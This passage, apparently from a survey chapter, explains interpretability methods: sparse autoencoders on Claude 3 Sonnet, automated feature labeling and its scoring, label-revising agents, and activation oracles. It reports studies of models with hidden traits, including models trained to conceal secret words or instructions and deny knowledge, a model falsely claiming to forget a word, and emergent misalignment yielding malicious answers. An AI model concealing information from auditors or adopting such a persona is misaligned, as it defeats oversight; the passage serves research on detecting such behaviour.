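Results from a one-layer model might not have carried over to the models people use. An SAE with 100 times as many features as a layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion weights, and it might have to train on much of the subject model's own training text to learn rare features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer.

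On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of at least 0.65. The method had therefore scaled, since a few hundred features out of millions could reconstruct most of an activation. But up to 35 per cent of the variance was still unexplained, and dead features had become a serious problem. They made up 2 per cent of the smallest SAE, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, which left about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues changed how they initialized and trained their SAEs on GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of the features in their largest one were dead as a result.

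Many of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was, on average, the most active feature when the model read the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. A feature for errors in code fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, so it wasn't simply detecting typos.

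Handpicked features can make a method look better than it is, so Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one and used the description to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed most of these features.

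The researchers could not measure well how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" may be broader than what the feature responds to, and the feature would then fail to activate on texts chosen to fit the label. Features were also less specific when weakly active. For example, some weak activations of the bridge feature were on other San Francisco landmarks.

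Few outside researchers can repeat experiments on a proprietary model, so open SAEs matter for checking these claims. Nanda released two with his replication, and by 2024 Joseph Bloom had published a set for every layer of the residual stream in GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind released a much larger collection in 2024, Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma 2 models. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Training SAEs on every layer of a model takes a lot of compute. With these collections, researchers who don't have that much can still study features or use the released SAEs as a baseline for their own methods.

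### How many features to look for

Researchers have to choose the number of features in an SAE, just as they choose the number of clusters in k-means, and they can't use the training loss to decide when to stop adding more. Templeton and colleagues did work out how best to divide a given amount of compute between features and training steps. The lowest achievable loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of compute reduced it by roughly the same proportion. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

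"Scaling Monosemanticity" also found that concepts that occur more often are more likely to get their own feature. The researchers took between 100 and 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which ones had a feature in each SAE. Common names nearly always had one, and rare names usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature was slightly lower than 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, that is about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

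SAEs can miss many of a model's features, which makes it difficult to use them to look for rare and dangerous behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. They think the full number of features may be larger by orders of magnitude, and that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did. An SAE can sometimes combine other features to represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, it can represent New York City with a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State.

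Larger dictionaries also divide features that smaller ones found, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. One of the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics.

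The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible for this. Suppose the dictionary has room for a legal French feature that points in the direction of (4, 3, 1). The SAE can then rebuild "juge" without error using that feature alone, at a weight of about 5.1, for a loss of about 5.1λ. Using the separate legal and French features gives a loss of 1 + 7λ. The loss is therefore lower with the specific feature whenever the dictionary has room for it. An SAE could then end up with a feature for every combination of subject and language, and lose much of its advantage over clustering.

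Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may push too far in this direction, but they suspect that many of the specific features are real. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add the two effects, raising the scores of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text lets it predict more precisely which nouns come next. They also suggest that there may be no single correct number of features, in which case a small dictionary would describe the model coarsely and a large one would describe it in more detail. Splitting would then do little harm, as long as researchers don't treat any one dictionary as the list of what the model represents.

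### Changing the output with features

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by *clamping* features, which means holding them at a fixed value while the model runs. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping the code error feature to a high value made the model print an error message for correct code. When the code was faulty, clamping the same feature to a strongly negative value made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

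Another feature responded to functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the model was given a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with this feature clamped to five times its maximum, it output 3 and an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is good evidence that later layers use the feature's direction to represent addition, since random damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce a coherent wrong answer with a matching explanation. But the clamped value was several times higher than any seen in normal use, so the experiment can show only how the model behaves when the feature is that strong.

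Switching features off avoids this problem. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much removing each active feature reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like intermediate steps toward the answer. When they asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected.

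A researcher who read only the most active features would have missed most of these steps. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Multiplying a feature's activation by the local sensitivity of the output to that feature gives an estimate of its effect, and takes less compute than measuring the effect directly. Eight of the ten features this estimate ranked highest were among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features reflected only the input or the output, possibly because the relevant computation took place in layers the team hadn't studied.

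### Finding concepts nobody looked for

Unlike linear probes, SAEs can find concepts nobody had thought to test for, which is much of their appeal. An SAE learns all its features in one training run, and a researcher can then check which are active on a puzzling prompt.

Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, provided an early example. The smallest SAE in the 2023 study had one base64 feature, and the one with 4,096 features had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but Bricken and colleagues couldn't at first tell what activated the third. A clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The feature fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text rather than images or other data. Probably no one would have built a probe to check whether a one-layer model makes this distinction.

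Templeton and colleagues report an example closer to safety researchers' concerns. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't delete a word from its input. One of the features active just before its answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would be active. However, clamping a feature for openness and honesty also worked, and honesty is one of the first things an investigator would have tried. They also write that the study doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety.

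OpenAI researchers took this approach further in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier work had shown that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. The researchers used an SAE to find features that were more active after such training than before. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations made such answers less common. The SAE comparison suggested that the training had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned in pretraining, and the steering results support this. Without the SAE, someone trying to explain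 the behaviour might have started by looking for features related to code or security.

An unsupervised method can also avoid a wrong guess about how the model represents something. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, first tested whether it had linear features for black and white pieces. Its features instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, would not have required the initial assumption. But an SAE might not have found the right features. They also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, whose SAEs found only 9 of the 180 features for the state of the board in Othello-GPT. An SAE can reveal something unexpected, but a concept's absence from its dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

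## The case for letting a language model label the parts

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come without labels. Supporters of automated labeling want a language model to write the labels because writing them by hand is slow. The expert annotator in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that pace, labeling the roughly 12 million live features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person about 360 years of full-time work.

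They also want a language model to test each label by using it to predict activations on new text, so that researchers don't have to judge labels by how plausible they sound.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 read these five excerpts, with the neuron's value next to every token, and wrote a short explanation. Then, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some new excerpts,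 and predicted the neuron's value at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

The score is the correlation between the true values a and the simulated values s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Suppose a neuron has the label "legal terms" and the text is "The judge read verdicts aloud". The true activations on the five words are (0, 8, 0, 6, 2), and the simulated ones are (0, 10, 0, 5, 0). The means are 3.2 and 3, the numerator is 62, and the two sums in the denominator are 52.8 and 80. The score is 62/√(52.8 · 80), or about 0.95. The simulation missed the weak activation on "aloud", but predicting it correctly would have raised the score only to 0.97, because strong activations largely determine the result.

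Most of the labels for GPT-2 XL scored badly. Choi and colleagues put the average at 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI wrote in its summary that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did, and the method did worse on larger subject models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. OpenAI was still optimistic, because more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher.

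A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or that the neuron doesn't have one. To tell these cases apart, the OpenAI team made "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns for which they knew the right explanation. Lee and colleagues tested another possible cause, the format of the evidence given to the explaining model. Numbers between all the words make a text hard to read, so they showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it made no significant difference, and the average stayed near 0.12, so typical neurons were still poorly explained.

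The choice of unit seems to matter more. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, confirmed that labels for SAE features score significantly higher than labels for neurons. The gap remained even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token, which makes neurons sparser and easier to label.

### When a high-scoring label is wrong

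*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's best labels, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the label.

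The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the text that fitted their labels. Only 50 per cent of the text on which they fired fitted those labels. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did no better on the new test.

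Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty label can score so well. GPT-4's score came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can expose the error. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5 per cent. The label would get a near-perfect score almost every time, although half of what it covers is wrong.

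The 50 per cent figure makes the labels look somewhat worse than they are, because the test counted any positive activation as firing, however weak, and GPT-4 had seen only the strongest activations. This doesn't explain why the neurons failed to fire on a third of the text that fitted their labels.

The labels did worse on the intervention test. Huang and colleagues gave the model sentences that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is", and replaced the values of some neurons with the values they had in a similar sentence about another country. If those neurons carry the location, the answer should change to the other country's capital. The researchers picked neurons by how well their labels and label scores matched the concept, and compared this with picking neurons at random. On most tasks, using the labels worked no better than picking at random. Labels about numbers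 did better, but still far worse than choosing the neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant words.

OpenAI had said that its labels described only which inputs activate a neuron, not the neuron's later effects, so the labels failed a test of something they weren't meant to describe. The test was also difficult for single neurons in general, since Huang and colleagues found no task where changing just one altered the model's answer as predicted. But anyone who wants to edit or steer a model needs to know which parts to change, and the comparison with correlated neurons shows that there were better candidates than the neurons chosen using the labels.

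Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is precise enough for these labels. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". One mentions pizza and related food items, which could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. They would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a short computer program.

### Cheaper ways to score a label

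Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at EleutherAI, argue that much of this computation is unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so someone who knew only when it was active, and guessed its average active value each time, would predict most of its variation. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, and they propose four ways to test it.

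In *detection*, a language model takes the label and several short texts, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection can give different results for the same label. Bills and colleagues found a neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't". Suppose its label is just "the word 'stop'". In a fuzzing test, the model might see "don't stop me" with either "stop" or "me" marked, and the label is enough to identify the correct marking. In a detection test, the same label would make the model wrongly predict that the neuron fires on "the bus stop". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests. However, detection reveals the error only if the test includes a text like "the bus stop", and few texts picked at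 random contain "stop". Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in simulation, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating texts needs more work.

*Surprisal* scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text itself. For a text x, a label z and a fixed dummy label z₀, the value of the label is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

With a good label, activating texts should have higher values than other texts. The score is the probability that a random activating text has a higher value than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. *Embedding* scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and the texts into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating text is closer to the label than a random non-activating one.

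Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. Those for simulation, fuzzing and detection assume that Llama 3.1 70B does the scoring.

| Score | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.34 |
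| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agree with human ratings at least as well as simulation scores do, and they cost less than a fifth as much. The agreement may be partly because the annotators gave their highest rating to labels that described the active tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Embedding scores are rougher but cheap enough to use for filtering out bad labels before a more careful check. Writing labels has also become cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

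### Weak activations and effects on output

OpenAI's procedure shows the explaining model only the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature, which can make it look more specific than it is. To test how much this matters, Paulo and colleagues generated labels in different ways for more than 500 features, then scored the labels on ten examples from each tenth of the activation range.

Labels based on the top examples were concise and good at excluding text that didn't activate the feature. But they missed many of the weaker activations, and their accuracy fell faster than that of other labels as activations weakened. Sampling examples from the whole range gave better scores on average, but it also made some labels too vague to be useful, because the explaining model tried to cover every example. Scoring the labels only on top examples, as was common, would have hidden the difference.

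Weak activations can affect a model's output. Choi and colleagues, who also wrote their labels from top examples, report that the neurons with the most influence on a particular output often had activations outside the top range. The labels might not describe such cases.

A label based on inputs can also miss what a feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6. The feature's effect on the output is easy to see, but to explain its inputs, a labeling model would have to identify what leads the subject model to predict a word about reputation.

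They propose *intervention scoring* for such features. The subject model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A language model then estimates how probable the label is given each continuation, and the score is the average of

log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | normal text)

A strong enough intervention could make a model repeat one word forever, which would be easy to label, but we would learn little about the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights. Features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores, which suggests that some seemingly uninterpretable features are just hard to describe from their inputs.

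Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed output-based labels further in 2025, using two methods. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the weights of the model's final scoring step, much as the logit lens does with a whole activation. This gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens show what the feature promotes. It doesn't require a search through millions of texts, but it ignores anything later layers do with the feature, so it is probably most reliable near the end of the model. The second method amplifies the feature while the model runs and records which tokens' scores change most, so it includes the effects of later layers.

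In one of their examples, phrases about bidding activate a feature that promotes words about warfare. A label based only on inputs would mention auctions, and one based only on outputs would mention war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest a more general label, such as competition and conflict. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf list this work under both input-based and output-based evaluation and find growing demand for causal tests of labels.

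### Training a model to write labels

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, found that label quality varies a great deal between attempts. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model proposed five labels. One was about stability and reliability and scored 0.08. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. The other three scored 0.28 or less. An obvious improvement is to generate many labels for each neuron and keep the highest-scoring one.

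This requires a cheap way of scoring, so they trained a small model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a neuron's activations from a label and a text. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained it to produce the best of the 50 on the first try. With 50 attempts, the trained version did as well as the original would have with about 150. They used it to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in the subject model, with 25 attempts for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. This cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

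On 100 random neurons, these automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human expert's. The expert wrote only about three labels per neuron, so the number of attempts may explain part of the difference. The scoring model had also been trained on labels much like the ones it scored. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the automated labels still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's.

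Absolute scores thus depend heavily on the simulating model. The rise in the average from 0.151 for GPT-2 XL to 0.61 doesn't mean that labels became four times as good, especially as the subject models and test texts also differ. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator could learn to give high scores to labels that people find less interpretable. Their tests, with 20 top-activating texts for every 5 random ones, also have the weakness that Huang and colleagues pointed out. Users of the labels encountered this problem when they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

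*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe features directly, including their own. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to describe some features that weren't in the training data. Part of this ability seemed to come from privileged access to their own internals, so the best model for labeling a feature may be the one that contains it. But their training answers came from existing interpretability methods, so the models could also learn to repeat those methods' mistakes.

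### Agents that test and revise labels

A model that only reads examples can't tell whether the "don't stop" neuron also fires on "the bus stop" unless the examples include that phrase. A human researcher would write the phrase and check. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations scored higher when it suggested possible counterexamples and then revised each explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

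In 2024, Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, an agent that applies this idea to neurons in image models. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how it works. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, proposes pictures that might activate a neuron and uses image tools to create or edit them. It then uses the resulting activations to design its next experiment. For example, if a neuron activated on a picture of a dog on grass, the agent could remove the dog and check whether the neuron still activated.

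*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies a similar loop to language models. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, then runs them through the subject model. It ranks the labels by their average position on seven scores. Four are versions of detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding scoring. The fifth is a language model's rating of how well the label fits the top examples. The last two measure whether the feature was more active on the intended prompts than on the controls, and by how much. The agent looks at where the highest-ranked labels performed worst, revises them and repeats the process a few times.

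For one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. Prompts written to fit that label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The best revised label added that the text was informal French, and prompts written to fit it activated the feature about 2.5 standard deviations more than the controls did. When several labels do about equally well, the agent reports that the feature is probably polysemantic and lists them all.

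Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also measured how often a revised label ranked above the one-shot label. Each feature had one one-shot label and up to four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. A revised label won for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the last on only 60 features. They conclude that revision consistently improves labels, but the results for Gemini and Claude are close to chance, and with GPT-4o-mini the one-shot label won almost twice as often as chance would predict. A fairer comparison would give the one-shot method five attempts as well, since Choi and colleagues showed that extra attempts alone improve the best score.

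The rankings also appear noisy. Two of the revised labels for the French feature have almost identical wording. Compared with the controls, the feature was 1.4 standard deviations more active on the prompts for one label and 0.7 standard deviations less active on the prompts for the other. The agent still ranked both above the original. Twelve prompts of each kind may be too few to distinguish good labels from those that scored well by chance. The case for agents therefore depends more on individual examples, such as the French feature, than on the overall win rates. In that example, the test provided evidence that one-shot labeling couldn't. Revision costs about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable but some 30 times the cost of a single label.

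A user with a question about Spanish or harmful requests must also know which of thousands of features to look at. To find them, a second agent records the SAE features active on prompts from several categories and links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours in a compressed version of the feature space. An algorithm then finds groups of prompts with many links among them, and statistical tests identify the features that are more active inside each group than outside it.

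With 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, the nearest-neighbour method produced the groups that best matched the languages. It scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while hierarchical clustering scored 0.13 and k-means 0.12. In a smaller run with 17 languages and 200 prompts each, the method scored only about 0.02 and produced 271 groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to having less data. The search also returns many irrelevant features. A language model judged only 6 of the 3,394 candidates for Arabic and Hebrew to be relevant.

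A better test of the search used a small transformer trained on Python code. Other researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons that help this model close quotation marks, and the agent found two of them in under two minutes. One of the two it missed fires on both single and double quotes, so that neuron couldn't help distinguish the prompt categories, which separated the two kinds of quote. The user has to supply the categories, and the search can miss any feature that doesn't differ between them.

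## The case for training a model to answer questions about activations

Even with labeled features, an investigator still has a lot of searching to do. Supporters of trained reader models propose to skip the list of features. They train a language model to accept activations as input alongside text. An investigator who suspects that a model is hiding a word can then ask "What is the secret word?" and get an answer in English.

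Proponents expect that large amounts of varied training data will produce a reader that can handle new questions, as it did for language models that answer questions about text. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether activations consist of clusters, sparse features or something else. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) adds that predictions about a model's behaviour provide a natural training signal, because researchers can check them against what the model does. The drawback is that the investigator gets an answer without the steps behind it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) acknowledges this and describes its method as a kind of black-box interpretability.

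### Patching an activation into a prompt

The first versions of this idea needed no training, because a language model already turns its own activations into words. In *Patchscopes* (2024), an investigator chooses a prompt, token, model and layer, copies the activation found there, and inserts it at a chosen place in another prompt. For example, the activation at "Paris" could replace X in "The meaning of the word X is", and the model would continue the sentence as if X were an ordinary word. The logit lens is a special case of this setup. *SelfIE* (2024) also uses a model's ability to produce text to explain its own activations.

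Both methods insert a middle-layer activation at the start of a model's computation, where ordinary training never puts one. This mismatch is a weakness because it makes the results depend on details such as the length of the inserted vector. Li and colleagues, who trained models to describe their own features, used SelfIE as a baseline. They tried each feature at five lengths, from its original length to 50 times that, and kept the best explanation. These explanations averaged 40 on a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to a reference label, while the same model scored 76 after training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the next method, LatentQA, as a way to address the mismatch.

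### Making questions from a known instruction

Training a model to answer questions about activations requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, and no such dataset existed. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) created one in *LatentQA* by deciding what the activations should contain. They gave the subject model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by a user message. Because the instruction was known, another language model could write questions about it, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and answer them. They compare this to training a model on questions about images, with activations in place of the images.

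If the reader always received the activations at the instruction's tokens, it could answer by working out the words of the instruction. Pan and colleagues therefore left these activations out of some examples and provided only those from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. The subject model's attention layers have copied some information about the instruction to these later tokens, and the reader has to use that information to answer.

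The reader starts as a copy of the subject model. Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of the subject and put them into layer 0 of the reader, where they replaced the reader's own values at a row of placeholder tokens. The question followed as ordinary text. Training then changed the reader's weights, but not the subject's, to minimize

−Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, question, activations)

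where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. This is the usual objective for training a language model to give a particular answer, except that part of the input consists of activations.

### Training activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer questions very different from those in its training. Researchers had previously tested such readers mostly on new examples of what they had learned, such as further user attributes. Karvonen and colleagues called their broader version an activation oracle. ICML, a machine learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2026.

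They trained each oracle on about a million examples:

- 64,000 examples came from Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions.
- Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- In the remaining 600,000, the oracle received the activations of one or more neighbouring tokens and had to predict the text just before or just after them.

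The prediction task needs no human labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding the labels of about 45,000 SAE features, but the results were mixed and they left the labels out.

A prompt to the oracle gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder to

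h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the subject model. This is the steering formula with α = 1. It gives every inserted vector the same relative strength, so one can also insert the difference between two activations without having to tune its length. They first tried replacing h outright, as Pan and colleagues had done, but during training the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew to as much as 100,000 times their original size. Adding the vector solved this problem.

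Training an oracle takes little compute compared with building a large model. The oracle for Qwen3 8B took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, and the one for Llama 3.3 70B took about 90 GPU hours on the newer H200. Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained the oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each subject model. The oracles also worked on layers in between that they hadn't been trained on, but did much worse near the start of the model.

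### The four audits

All four main tests used *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately gave a hidden trait. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on the original models' activations, then applied them to the modified versions without further training. Three of the tests used models from a 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues.

In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers told each model to reveal its word, using a prompt that did not contain it, then gave the oracle the activations from that prompt and asked it to name the word. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best interpretability method in the earlier study, which was based on the logit lens. This is a large improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four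 times out of five.

The other two secrets were easier to recover. Some versions of Gemma behaved as if the user were a particular gender but denied knowing it. The oracle named the gender correctly 97 per cent of the time, though there were only two possible answers. In the third test, versions of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions written in base64 without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

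Cywiński and colleagues had also tried methods that don't use activations. The best of these had the model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three tests and did worse on the third.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of these tests and used separate validation prompts to choose the better one. This took much less tuning than the earlier methods, but it still requires models whose secrets the researchers know. On Taboo, the activation of a single well-chosen token also worked noticeably better than activations from the whole sequence, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model could not easily find out which token to use.

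The fourth test was to identify what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports or give bad medical advice. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. They then asked the original and modified models for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other on the first ten tokens. The oracle described the differences in words. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also talk to both models, used ten of these descriptions to work out what the modified model had learned.

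The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful. The Activation Difference Lens, a 2025 method, did equally well, although its users had to tune its steering strength over about 100 runs. Both slightly outperformed agents that could only talk to the models. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that much higher scores were possible, because only one of the six modified models behaved badly much outside its own topic. The test therefore can't show whether an oracle would notice broader misalignment.

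### How much varied training data helps

If the case for training readers is right, training on a wider range of tasks should improve results on tasks that weren't in training. Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model, a model trained only on the instruction questions, one also trained on the yes-or-no questions, and the full oracle. The full oracle did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and in the other two its score was within the margin of error of the best.

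Even a reader trained only on instruction questions came close to the best earlier interpretability methods on all three secrets. But it was less stable, scoring 91 per cent on the gender test with the best learning rate (the size of the steps in training) and only 65 per cent with the second-best.

Adding tasks also adds examples, so the researchers ran another comparison on Qwen3 8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. Most scores improved when 60 per cent of the examples were text prediction, even though this left fewer question-and-answer examples. Using all one million examples improved them again. Variety therefore seems to help as well as quantity, though this comparison involved one model and one additional task.

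Results on a test called PersonaQA are less encouraging. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2025 paper, introduced the test and expressed doubt that readers do more than recover the input text. In their own version, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as that Maria Silva likes pizza, then took activations from a text containing only the person's name. With more training tasks, the oracles for the open models improved from about 5 to 14 per cent correct. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but broader training made no clear difference to its score.

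The modified models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracles failed to recover most of the facts the models could give. But the models did barely better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may not have been fully present in the activations when the model had processed only a name, in which case no method could have recovered them from those activations.

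Karvonen and colleagues say the oracles often guess wrongly and tend to answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* later reported that the public Qwen3 oracles gave vague and invented answers.

### Answering through a list of concepts

The predictive concept decoders of Huang and colleagues, at Transluce, are an attempt to make a reader's answers easier to check. An encoder first turns each activation a into a short list of concepts:

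a′ = E · TopK(W · a + b)

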